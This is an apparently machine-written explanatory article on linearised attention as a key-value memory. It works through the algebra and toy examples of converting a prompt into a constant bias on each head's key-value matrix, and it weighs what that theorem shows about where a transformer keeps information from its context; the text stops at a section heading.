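# Linearised attention as a key-value memory: where a transformer keeps information from its context

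## Attention and its key-value matrix

Attention is the step at which a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, draws on earlier words while processing the current one. Standard attention keeps a separate record of every earlier word, so its store grows with the text. Linearised attention adds these records together into one matrix of constant size, the key-value matrix. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) used this property to turn a prompt into a constant term inside the model. They inferred that the key-value matrix holds the information a model takes from its context. Judging that inference requires elementary algebra and considerable evidence about what the parts of an attention layer do.

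### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens to translate English into German. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the paper's base model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a typical language model, each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Only attention moves information between tokens; the feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts each position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

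In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream. Every attention or feed-forward component reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added at that position.

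An attention layer consists of several heads (eight in the base model of 2017). Each head adds its output to the stream independently of the others, so it is enough to describe the mathematics of one. The head multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to produce three shorter vectors. The *query* describes the information to search for, the *key* describes what the token can be found by, and the *value* is the content the token passes on.

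The *attention score* between two tokens is the similarity of one token's query to the other's key. In standard attention, the head takes the dot product of the current query with every key and divides it by √d, where d is the number of components in a key. (Without this scaling the dot products of long vectors grow large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would starve training of usable gradients.) It then exponentiates these raw scores and divides each by their sum. This last operation is the softmax, and it yields normalised scores that are positive and add up to one. The head's result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its normalised score. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation reads

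softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separate things. The queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, while the information it moves from them into the residual stream depends on the values and the output matrix.

A model that generates text one token at a time must not use tokens that do not exist yet, so a *causal mask* sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives that token a weight of zero. Since later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, an earlier token's keys and values never change, and the model can compute them once and store them in the *KV cache*. The cache grows by one key and one value per token in each head that keeps its own, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains in its survey of attention designs. For a single head with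 64-component keys and values, the cache for 10,000 tokens holds 1.28 million numbers.

*In-context learning* is the ability of a trained model to pick up a task from its context without any change to its weights. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model can supply the French for the fourth. Chen and colleagues ignore the internal structure of such demonstrations and define the *prompt* as any run of tokens that comes first and the *input* as the tokens that follow it. In a causal transformer, the prompt's content can reach the input's tokens only through the keys and values computed from the prompt in each layer. This is true of every kind of attention, but linearised attention holds the information in an unusually compact form.

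### Two orders of multiplication

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, began by writing attention in a more general form. Let sim(q, k) be any function that assigns a non-negative similarity to a query and a key. The output for token i is then a weighted average of values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ)

Setting sim(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d) gives softmax attention. Because the exponential depends on the query and key jointly, the model can't compute any part of the sum until it has the query, and it has to go through every stored key for each new query.

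Linearised attention uses a similarity that factorises, sim(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k), where the *feature map* φ acts on each vector by itself. The numerator, written as a row vector, can now be rearranged in two steps:

Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼᵀ = Σⱼ φ(qᵢ)ᵀ φ(kⱼ) vⱼᵀ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀ [ Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼᵀ ]

The first step only rewrites the dot product as a row times a column. The second moves φ(qᵢ) out of the sum, since it is the same for every j, so the bracket does not contain the query. Each term in the bracket is an outer product, a column times a row, which gives a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is component a of φ(kⱼ) times component b of vⱼ.

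For all tokens at once, and with φ as the identity so that queries and keys stay as they are, the same rearrangement reads

(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

The two sides are equal because matrix multiplication is associative, but they use different intermediate results. On the left, the head first computes a table of raw attention scores, with one entry for every pair of tokens. On the right, it first combines the keys and values into a matrix, without computing a score for any pair of tokens. With 10,000 tokens and 64-component vectors, the table has 100 million entries and the matrix has 4,096.

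Softmax attention cannot multiply Kᵀ by V first, because the softmax must be applied to QKᵀ before V comes in. No finite feature map φ reproduces softmax attention exactly, since, as Katharopoulos and colleagues point out, the feature map for the exponential has infinitely many components. Linearised attention is therefore a different mechanism, and results about it need further argument before they apply to ordinary transformers. For their experiments, Katharopoulos and colleagues chose the simple map φ(x) = elu(x) + 1, which equals x + 1 for positive x and eˣ otherwise. This map keeps every component positive, so every similarity is positive too. Richer maps require more computation. For example, a polynomial similarity of degree two has an exact finite map with about d² components, so it saves computation only when the text has more than d² tokens.

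Chen and colleagues gave the bracketed sum its name. The *key-value matrix* is

A = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ) vⱼᵀ

and they remark that the literature has hardly explored it, largely because classic attention contains no such object. Beside it stands the *normaliser*, the term that divides the output. It has a running sum of its own, z = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ), and the division is by φ(qᵢ)·z.

The causal mask needs a small adjustment. A single product KᵀV would mix in later tokens, so each position requires its own partial sum. The model gets these partial sums by updating two quantities as it goes, both starting from zero:

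Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ) vᵢᵀ

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

oᵢᵀ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀ Sᵢ / (φ(qᵢ)·zᵢ)

Sᵢ is the key-value matrix after i tokens. Researchers usually call it the *state* in this token-by-token form. A network that carries a state forward and updates it at each step is a recurrent neural network, or RNN, which explains the title of the 2020 paper. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported generation up to 4,000 times faster than with softmax attention on very long sequences, at similar quality on their image and speech tasks.

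Many later models drop the normaliser, so each head keeps only the matrix. Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025) note in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* that the normaliser has proved unnecessary in practice, given a suitable feature map.

### Two tokens by hand

Suppose a head has processed two tokens. The first has key (1, 0) and value (2, 0), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (0, 3). A later token has query (1, 1). To keep the sums short, let φ be the identity, and omit the normaliser and the later token's own key and value.

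Through the scores, the head compares the query with each key:

- (1, 1)·(1, 0) = 1
- (1, 1)·(0, 1) = 1

It then weights the values by these raw scores and adds them: 1 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 3) = (2, 3).

To compute the output using the matrix, the head first forms the outer product of each key with its value. The first token gives [[2, 0], [0, 0]], where each inner bracket is a row, and the second gives [[0, 0], [0, 3]]. Their sum is the key-value matrix [[2, 0], [0, 3]]. Multiplying this matrix on the left by the query gives 1×2 + 1×0 = 2 for the first component and 1×0 + 1×3 = 3 for the second, so the output is again (2, 3).

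The head could discard both tokens once the matrix was complete, before the query arrived. The matrix also works as a lookup table. The query (1, 0) matches the first key and returns the first value, (2, 0). The match is exact because the two keys are perpendicular. If they overlapped, the result would also include part of the second value.

Softmax attention can give a different output on the same numbers. For the query (1, 0), and without the scaling by √d, it gives the two tokens weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 and returns roughly (1.46, 0.81). For the query (1, 1), it weights the tokens equally and returns (1, 1.5). Linearised attention gives the same output for this second query once the normaliser is restored, since z = (1, 1) and the result is divided by 2.

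The addition does lose some information. Another text might have three tokens, the first as before and two more that share the key (0, 1) and have the values (0, 1) and (0, 2). Its key-value matrix is also [[2, 0], [0, 3]]. The normaliser distinguishes the two texts, because its sum is now (1, 2), but the matrix alone does not. Tan and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the state may carry information from the entire preceding text, but the individual tokens can no longer be selected separately.

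### Fast weights, 1991 to the present

The recurrence is older than the transformer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace it to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber, the third of these authors, published between 1991 and 1993. In an ordinary neural network the weights stay fixed after training and only the activations vary with the input. *Fast weights* vary with the input as well. Schmidhuber's design had a slow network, trained by gradient descent, which produced two vectors a and b at every step. The outer product of the two went into the weight matrix of a second, fast network, which then processed the current input x:

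Wᵢ = σ(Wᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ ⊗ bᵢ)

yᵢ = Wᵢ xᵢ

Here ⊗ is the outer product and σ is an activation function. If σ is replaced by the identity, a is the value, b is the key, and W multiplies a query instead of the raw input, the result is linearised attention without a normaliser, with W as the transpose of S. This claim of priority calls for some caution because it comes from one of the claimants, but any reader can check the algebra behind it.

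Memories built from outer products go back further still, to Karl Steinbuch's work in 1961, Teuvo Kohonen's in 1972 and John Hopfield's networks of 1982. Schlag and colleagues regard the 1991 network as new because it learned which patterns to associate, whereas the earlier systems applied a pre-wired rule to patterns supplied from outside. Schmidhuber was already writing of "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues with showing, in 2016, that unnormalised attention is equivalent to these older systems. Katharopoulos and colleagues reached the recurrence in 2020 while looking for a way to process long sequences more efficiently. A year later, Schlag and colleagues connected the two lines of work and used the older view to ask how much such a matrix can hold and how a model might correct what it has already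 stored.

Versions of the mechanism that add gates and correction rules to the update are now widely used. Tan and colleagues compared eleven high-performing open-weight models as they stood in September 2026. Five of them, including Kimi K3 and three Qwen3.8 models, combine recurrent layers of this type with layers that look up individual tokens, mostly in a ratio of three to one. All eleven use at least some token-level lookup.

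### The other "key-value memories"

The feed-forward part of a transformer layer has also been called a key-value memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) showed that it has a form much like attention. Leaving out bias terms, it computes f(xKᵀ)V, where x is the token's vector, f is a non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero, and K and V are both trained weight matrices. Each row of K acts as a key, and its match with x gives a coefficient that weights the corresponding row of V.

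Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 passages of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the top layer responded to text about television shows, and another in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes". The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's highest-scoring token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on the same decomposition.

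The feed-forward key-value pairs are parameters that reflect regularities in the training text and stay the same whatever the prompt contains. An attention head's key-value matrix starts from zero with each new text and is built entirely by applying the trained projections to that text. The two also differ mathematically, because the feed-forward layer applies a function f between its two matrices, much as softmax attention applies the softmax between QKᵀ and V, so K and V cannot be multiplied together in advance. Confusingly, Irie and colleagues use "key-value memory" for the KV cache of softmax attention and call the key-value matrix "fast weight memory".

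### Which product to look at

Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has long examined attention scores. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues inspected these scores and suggested that self-attention could yield more interpretable models, since many heads appeared to follow the grammar and meaning of a sentence. Attention scores are easy to inspect because they form a table with one number for each pair of tokens, which can be printed with the words along both edges. The rows and columns of a key-value matrix are harder to interpret because they correspond to components of keys and values, which have no labels.

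Chen and colleagues wrote that people typically study the interaction of queries and keys, yet in linearised attention the key-value matrix itself appears to capture contextual information. The score table QKᵀ and the matrix KᵀV are intermediate steps in two ways of computing the same output, but only KᵀV can be computed without a query. If a model does keep its context in KᵀV, it is unclear what studies of the scores have been measuring and what researchers would find by examining KᵀV instead.

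## Turning a prompt into a bias on the key-value matrix

Many applications put the same prompt, such as a page of instructions or a set of worked examples, before every input. Chen and colleagues asked whether one could alter a model once so that it gives exactly the same outputs without the prompt as it did with it. They proved that this is possible for linearised attention if each attention head gains a new parameter, a constant matrix (here called the context bias) that the head adds to its key-value matrix. They base their claim that the key-value matrix holds contextual information on this result.

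### Why the trained weights cannot absorb a prompt

The simplest case is linear attention with no feature map, normaliser or position information. Let the rows of X be the vectors of the input's tokens, and the rows of X′ those of the prompt's tokens. A head computes its keys as XW_K and its values as XW_V, where W_K and W_V are trained matrices, so the input alone gives the key-value matrix W_Kᵀ XᵀX W_V. Putting the prompt in front adds a second term, W_Kᵀ X′ᵀX′ W_V. To absorb the prompt into the existing weights, one would need replacement matrices U_K and U_V with

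U_Kᵀ XᵀX U_V = W_Kᵀ XᵀX W_V + W_Kᵀ X′ᵀX′ W_V

for every possible input X. When X consists of zeros, the left side is zero, while the right side is the prompt's own key-value matrix, which in general is not. No replacement weights can satisfy the equation.

The conclusion also holds for ordinary tokens, which matters because one might object that no real text produces a vector of zeros, and that such a token would have a query of zero and therefore an output of zero in either model. If a one-token input is changed to contain that token twice, the input's contribution to the last token's output doubles under any weights, but the prompt's contribution stays the same. Replacement weights that give the right output for the single token therefore give the wrong one for the repeated token, unless the prompt contributed nothing.

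Chen and colleagues considered restricting the inputs so that XᵀX could never be zero. They gave this up and added free parameters instead, because suitable weights might not exist or might not be unique, and because the restriction would vary with the input.

Feed-forward weights offer another place to put a prompt, and there an exact solution exists even for softmax attention, at a price. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, compared the normalised vector z that reaches the feed-forward part without the context with the vector z_C that reaches it with the context. Changing a weight matrix W by

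ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

makes the new matrix act on z exactly as W acts on z_C. A second change, to a scale at the layer's output, makes up the remaining difference in the residual stream. But z and z_C belong to one particular token, so the patch does too. In their tests on Google's Gemma 3 models, the team recomputed the weights for every token the model generated.

A single reusable patch is not exact. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, fitted one by least squares to the patches of many tokens. On sums and products of three single-digit numbers, the patched model matched the prompted model's 100% accuracy. On naming a country's capital, accuracy fell from 79.0% with the instruction to 47.6% with the patch. When the patch stored a new 32-entry dictionary, the model answered 91% of questions correctly if they were worded as in the fitting data,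 and 42.7% if they were not. The context bias is both exact and reusable, but it requires linearised attention and an extra parameter that ordinary transformers lack.

### The bias that replaces a prompt

In plain linear attention the theorem takes one line. Let Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the input's tokens, and K′ and V′ the keys and values of the prompt's tokens. Then

Q(KᵀV + K′ᵀV′) = Q(KᵀV + b_KV), with b_KV = K′ᵀV′

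The causal mask changes nothing here. Every input token comes after the whole prompt, so each token's partial sum contains all of K′ᵀV′.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, had already split attention into these two terms. They noted that gradient descent also changes a weight matrix by adding outer products, and interpreted the prompt's term as an implicit training step. This interpretation is loose, because the "initial weights" in their formula are the input's own key-value matrix, which changes with every input, and because they derived the formula by dropping the softmax from models that have one. Chen and colleagues turned the added matrix into an actual parameter and extended the argument to feature maps, normalisers, positions and many layers.

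Positions complicate the formula. Without them, linear attention would treat the prompt as an unordered collection of key-value pairs. Rotary position encoding, a widely used remedy, divides each query and key into pairs of components and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write R(m) for the rotation at position m. The method works because R(i)ᵀR(j) = R(j−i), an identity that *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives as its key property: the similarity of two tokens depends only on the distance between them. (The appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper states the rule for combining rotations with a plus sign, R(a+b) = R(a) + R(b). This must be a misprint, since rotations combine by multiplication, and the proof itself multiplies them.)

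With rotary positions and both biases, a head computes

oᵢᵀ = (R(i)φ(qᵢ))ᵀ [ Σⱼ R(j)φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ + b_KV ] / ( φ(qᵢ)·(zᵢ + b_D) )

where j runs from 1 to i, and b_D is a constant vector added to the normaliser's running sum. The normaliser uses unrotated queries and keys. With a positive feature map this keeps the divisor positive, which rotation would not guarantee.

The general theorem gives the biases that replace a prompt of M tokens:

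new b_KV = R(−M) b_KV + Σⱼ R(j−M) φ(k′ⱼ) v′ⱼᵀ

new b_D = b_D + Σⱼ φ(k′ⱼ)

Here j runs from 1 to M. The head then gives the same outputs on the tokens of any input as it would with the old biases and the prompt placed before the input.

The shift by M follows from the identity for rotations. With the prompt present, the input's i-th token stands at position M+i, and its rotated similarity to the j-th prompt token is

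(R(M+i)φ(qᵢ))ᵀ R(j)φ(k′ⱼ) = φ(qᵢ)ᵀ R(j−M−i) φ(k′ⱼ) = (R(i)φ(qᵢ))ᵀ R(j−M)φ(k′ⱼ)

The last expression rotates the query as if it were at position i with no prompt in front. To preserve its distance from the query, the prompt's key must also move back by M places. A two-token prompt therefore occupies positions −1 and 0, with the input starting at position 1. A bias from an earlier conversion also moves back by M places, so new prompts can push older ones to the left. The similarity of two input tokens doesn't change, since both move by the same amount.

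### The two-token example, continued

The prompt is the two tokens from the earlier example, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (2, 0) and (0, 3). The input is a third token with key (1, 1), value (1, 1) and query (1, 0). As before, φ is the identity, and the sums leave out positions and the normaliser.

With the prompt in place, the query's scores against the three keys are 1, 0 and 1. The output is 1 × (2, 0) + 0 × (0, 3) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1).

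After conversion, the prompt is stored only as the bias [[2, 0], [0, 3]]. The input token contributes the outer product [[1, 1], [1, 1]], and the sum of the two matrices is [[3, 1], [1, 4]]. The query (1, 0) selects the first row, so the output is (3, 1), as before. Without the bias, the output would have been (1, 1).

Adding the normaliser requires the second bias, b_D, which is the sum of the prompt's keys. Here b_D = (1, 1) and the input's key adds another (1, 1), so the divisor is (1, 0)·(2, 2) = 2 and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5). Converting the matrix but omitting b_D would make the divisor 1 and the output twice as large as it should be. In a model with a normaliser, the key-value matrix therefore holds only part of the prompt's effect.

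### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues require the model to be autoregressive, which the causal mask ensures. If the prompt's tokens could attend to the input, the first layer would mix the input into their vectors, and their keys and values from the second layer onwards would depend on the input. A bias calculated for one input would then be wrong for another. Most current language models are autoregressive.

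Chen and colleagues also assume that the model encodes relative positions. Some models instead add a position vector to each token before the first layer. In such a model, removing an M-token prompt moves the first input token from position M+1 to position 1, which changes its vector and everything computed from it. They treat the assumption as a convenience, because a correction after the input layer could undo this change. Numbering the input tokens from M+1 would also work.

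The third assumption is that the prompt adds the same amount to the normaliser whatever input follows. This is true of a running sum and of a normaliser fixed at 1. It would fail for a divisor that depended on the largest key so far, because a larger key in the input would remove the prompt's contribution. The assumption holds for the attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues and for most of its popular successors.

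### Converting a whole model

A deep model needs a pair of biases for each head in each attention layer, and a later layer's keys and values depend on what earlier layers did to the prompt. The conversion therefore runs the prompt through the model once. Feed-forward and normalisation layers act on each token separately, so the algorithm simply applies them to the prompt's tokens. At an attention layer it takes three steps:

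1. It computes the queries, keys and values of the prompt's tokens from the previous layer's results.
2. It calculates the new b_KV and b_D by the formulas above and stores them.
3. It computes the layer's outputs for the prompt's own tokens, which the next layer needs.

The third step as printed appears to contain an error: its numerator uses the new b_KV, but its denominator uses the old b_D. The new bias already contains the whole prompt, so adding it to the prompt's own running sum would count the prompt twice and give the first prompt token information from later tokens. The theorem compares the converted model with the original model reading the prompt, and the original model has only the old bias. Step three therefore needs the old b_KV, which is zero at the first conversion. The paper's companion algorithm for softmax models is consistent with this correction, since it leaves out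 the new bias when it updates the prompt's tokens. The mistake would go unnoticed in a model with one attention layer, because no later layer would use the faulty outputs, but in a deeper model the error would spread through the later layers.

The experiments suggest that the code did not count the prompt twice. Chen and colleagues converted linear-attention models of five sizes and compared the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes next-token probabilities, before and after the conversion. Averaged over 100 randomly generated prompts and inputs, the relative difference was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for a model with 205,000 parameters and 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ for one with 1.98 billion, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in size. Differences this small are rounding errors, and counting the prompt twice would have produced much larger ones.

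A second experiment used a task that a model can solve only from its context. The texts consisted of upper- and lower-case letters, five of which served as triggers. Any letter could follow the first "a" in a text, but the same letter had to follow every later "a" in that text. A 12-layer linear-attention model with rotary positions predicted these letters correctly in 99.95% of cases with the prompt and 2.23% without it, close to the 1.9% expected from guessing among 52 letters. With the prompt removed but converted into a bias, it again scored 99.95%. The theorem guarantees identical outputs, so the matching accuracy checks the implementation and shows how much of the task depended on the prompt, but it is not separate evidence about how the model organises what it stores.

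Chen and colleagues also trained the modified architecture from scratch, with the biases as ordinary trainable parameters. Training was slightly faster than without them. In this use of the bias, gradient descent sets the matrix and no prompt is involved. The result comes only from the same letter task. They also tried an approximate conversion on GPT-2, an older language model with softmax attention.

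### Saving the state and starting from it

In the token-by-token form, the running sums S and z start from zero. Adding a constant to every Sᵢ has the same effect as changing the starting value, so the context bias is equivalent to setting S₀ = b_KV and z₀ = b_D. Apart from the shift in position, these are the values the two sums reach by the end of the prompt. Conversion therefore means running the model on the prompt, saving its state and starting every later input from there. Chen and colleagues point this out and suggest extending the method to other recurrent designs by storing the prompt in the initial state.

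For many of those designs the initial state is the better description, because a constant bias would be wrong. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Retentive Network*, introduced a model called RetNet that multiplies its state by a fixed factor γ, slightly below one, before adding each new pair:

Sₙ = γSₙ₋₁ + kₙvₙᵀ

Chen and colleagues list RetNet among the models that meet their conditions because its normaliser is constant, but their formula for the bias omits the decay factor γ. With γ = ½ in the two-token example, the state after the prompt is [[1, 0], [0, 3]]. The model halves this state when the input token arrives, and the query (1, 0) returns (1.5, 1). Their formula adds the saved state as a constant, which would return (2, 1). RetNet's factors are much closer to one, but in the head with γ = 31/32 the prompt's contribution still drops to about 4% of its original size after 100 input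 tokens.

The theorem can be repaired for RetNet. Sun and colleagues' derivation shows that γ can be absorbed into the position factors by multiplying the query at position n by γⁿ and the key at position m by γ⁻ᵐ. Moving the prompt back by M places then rescales its keys as well as rotating them, and the query's factor γⁿ supplies the decay.

Newer models compute their decay from the text itself. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, write the general update as

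Sₜ = Aₜ(Sₜ₋₁) + Bₜ

where Aₜ is a linear operation on the old state, Bₜ is what the new token writes, and both depend on the current token. The input's own tokens now determine what becomes of the prompt's state, so no matrix that stays the same at every step can replace the prompt. Starting from the saved state remains exact.

Systems that serve hybrid models, which combine recurrent and softmax layers, already routinely store checkpoints of the recurrent state so that requests with the same opening can share the work of processing it. SGLang, for example, saves a checkpoint every 8,192 tokens by default. A checkpoint is the same size however many tokens it covers, and Liu and colleagues put that size at about 49 MiB for the hybrid model Qwen3.5-4B, as much as the model's KV cache needs for some 1,500 tokens.

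In this view, the conversion is less remarkable than the paper's title suggests. The "model weights" it produces are the saved result of reading a prompt, and the trained weights do not change. It is exact because, in any recurrent network, the past can affect the future only through the state, whether or not the state consists of keys and values. With softmax attention, too, a server can store a prompt's KV cache and continue from it without loss. Liu and colleagues treat this as the standard case, which hybrid models complicate. An exact restart is therefore not enough to show that key-value matrices have a special role.

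The state has a fixed size. In a model without decay, it is a sum in which the prompt's part stays separate from the input's, and each prompt token adds one outer product of known form. A researcher can therefore subtract, inspect or train the prompt's part, which recurrence alone does not guarantee.

Adding the biases from two separately converted prompts is correct within a single layer, once positions and decay are taken into account, but not in a stack of layers. From the second layer onwards, the second prompt's keys and values depend on whether the model has already read the first. Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024), in *State Soup*, measured the difference in Mamba, a recurrent language model with input-dependent decay. They split 10,000 texts into three pieces of 100 tokens, processed the first two separately, and combined the states with the correct decay. The model predicted the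 third piece better from the combined state than from the state of the second piece alone, but worse than from a state produced by reading both in order. The formula of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem when it converts prompts one after another, with the earlier bias in place while the model reads the later prompt.

### The inference and the untested alternatives

The general theorem led Chen and colleagues to propose studying the key-value matrix. It suggested to them a "profound connection" between keys and values, and they said the interaction of the two could be a whole field of research. They wrote only that the matrix "appears" to capture contextual information, and their experiments measure only whether the converted model's outputs match. They did not examine how a key-value matrix represents a fact or a rule from the prompt, or compare what one could learn from the matrix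 with what one could learn from the scores.

They also asked whether scaling terms, or small neural networks that approximate the key-value matrix, might work better than a bias, but tested neither. In their appendix, they rejected a scaling term as a way of converting prompts because the input's tokens could be scaled in the same way. Multiplying an empty key-value matrix by any factor also leaves it empty, so scaling alone cannot supply a missing prompt, though it might still adjust what the input has written.

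According to the same appendix, placing special starting tokens in the key-value matrix would reproduce the bias but take more computation. Another proposal is to make the prompt's term part of the feed-forward computation in models such as GPT-J, which run attention and the feed-forward part side by side and add the results. This would work only if the model had linearised attention with a constant normaliser, which GPT-J does not. Chen and colleagues also suggested building an entire feed-forward network into the key-value matrix, which they thought would fit the matrix's "special significance", but they added that such claims would need detailed experiments. Some of that work has since begun, for example with PrefixMemory-Tuning, which trains a matrix to have the effect of a prompt.

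## What it means for information to be in one part of a model

Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion about contextual information in two steps. When they define the key-value matrix, they observe that adding tokens to a text leaves φ(qᵢ) unchanged and alters only the matrix. After proving the general theorem, they infer that the matrix captures the context. With the normaliser included, the argument runs:

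1. Putting a prompt in front of an input changes a layer's key-value matrix and normaliser, but not the feature-mapped queries of the input's tokens.
2. The prompt can affect later outputs only through the matrix and the normaliser.
3. Contextual information is therefore in the key-value matrix.

The claim about queries is true of the first layer but generally false of the layers above it. The claim about routes is true of a model whose attention layers are all linearised. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "in" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

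### Four senses of "in"

In the running example, the two-token prompt has the key-value matrix [[2, 0], [0, 3]]. If we again leave out positions and the normaliser, a later token with query (1, 0), key (1, 1) and value (1, 1) outputs (3, 1) after this prompt and (1, 1) without it.

A quantity is a *sufficient summary* of a context if, once it is known, the original context makes no difference to any later output. In the example, the matrix is a sufficient summary of the prompt because the head uses nothing else from the prompt, whatever tokens follow. A context can have many sufficient summaries. Here, the list of the prompt's keys and values is another, as is the prompt's text.

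Information is *decodable* from a quantity if a probe can recover it. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some fact about the context from the numbers inside the network. In the example, a probe could read the 3 from the lower right entry of the matrix. It would succeed even if every later query had the form (c, 0), so that no output depended on that entry. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the network uses the information.

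A component is *necessary* if deleting it damages the output. Setting the prompt's matrix to zero changes the output from (3, 1) to (1, 1), so the prompt's effect disappears. Deleting one component can miss information stored in two places, because the remaining copy may be enough to preserve the output.

A quantity is *causally effective* under patching if replacing it with its value from another run changes the output accordingly. If another prompt had the matrix [[0, 3], [2, 0]], patching it in would change the output to (1, 4), the same as if the head had read that prompt. Such a result shows that the quantity can control the output, but not that the model normally relies on it.

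Most experiments on real models test single heads or small groups of them. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) combined three kinds of test on models that answer questions, with or without a document to consult. In Llama 3.1, which has 1,024 heads, they deleted the 20 heads that contributed most in a given setting. Recall, a measure of how much of the correct answer appears in the reply, fell by between 14% and 64% depending on the setting, while deleting random heads barely changed it. They also took the outputs of heads that process the question and inserted them into a run on a biography without a question. The model then answered the missing question with a recall of about 95%, compared with 18% when the outputs came from random heads. They also trained a linear probe on heads that copy words from the document, to tell whether an answer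 came from the document or from the model's training. The probe's area under the ROC curve was 95%, where 50% is chance.

These tests concern different heads and different information (the answer, the question, and the answer's origin), so they do not support a single conclusion about where the model keeps information from its context.

### What the conversion theorem establishes

The claim that a prompt acts only through the matrix S and the normaliser z depends on attention being the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. This is also why Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace all in-context learning to attention heads. The claim holds for a model built entirely from linearised heads, which keep only the running sums S and z from the prompt. It fails for hybrid models, whose softmax layers also keep a KV cache, and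 for models that use a short convolution before attention to combine each token with the few before it.

Chen and colleagues write that capturing the prompt's hidden states in a recurrent network "is sufficient". The theorem establishes that information is "in" a part of the model in this sense of sufficiency, where the part is the matrices and normaliser sums from every head in every layer, taken together.

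Two of the other senses follow for the complete set. The conversion is a patch that inserts all of these quantities into a run without the prompt, which restores the prompt's whole effect. Deleting them all is equivalent to removing the prompt, which reduced accuracy in the letter task to chance.

Neither result extends to individual parts of the set. The theorem does not identify which layer or head holds a given fact, or guarantee that a linear probe could find the fact anywhere. Similarly, a full copy of a computer's memory contains the document that someone is editing, but does not indicate its address or file format. Interpretability researchers want to know where a fact is stored and in what form, so the theorem limits where they need to look but does not shorten the search much.

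### Queries in later layers

The first layer computes a token's query directly from the token's own vector, so the prompt cannot change it. The layer then adds its output to the residual stream, from which the second layer computes its queries.

Suppose the later token of the running example starts with (1, 0) in two components of its residual stream. The first layer adds (3, 1) to them after the prompt and (1, 1) without it, giving (4, 1) or (2, 1). Suppose also that a second-layer head uses these two components as its query. If the stored keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head weights their values in the ratio 4 to 1 after the prompt and 2 to 1 without it. A prompt can therefore change the second layer's output even if that layer's key-value matrix stays the same.

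In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect in language models with softmax attention, which compute their queries in the same way. They wrote prompts made of worked examples, two thirds of which fitted more than one rule, such as a character that stays the same when transformed and so fits both "transform" and "copy". The remaining third settled which rule applied. They then replaced the examples with ones from an unrelated task, kept the final item, recorded the last token's queries, and patched these queries into the original run. On most of the ambiguous tasks, attention shifted from the informative examples towards the ambiguous ones. The original queries must therefore have contained information from the examples about which ones to attend to. Capitalisation tasks were the main exception, because there the final item did most to guide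 the choice. On unambiguous tasks, they found no single pattern.

The claim about queries is therefore false in general, and no single layer's matrix above the first can be all that the prompt contributes to that layer. The matrices and normalisers of all layers together are still sufficient. The input's tokens and what the prompt left in the first layer's matrix and normaliser determine everything the first layer adds to the input's residual streams. Those streams determine the input's queries, keys and values in the second layer. Combined with what the prompt left in the second layer, these determine that layer's outputs, and so on up to the top of the model. The extra 2 in the query (4, 1) came from the first layer's matrix.

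In experiments, it matters whether a researcher replaces the matrix in one layer or in all of them. If only one layer gets a matrix from another prompt, the original prompt still influences that layer's queries. The result mixes two contexts, and neither prompt would produce it alone.

### Function vectors and task vectors

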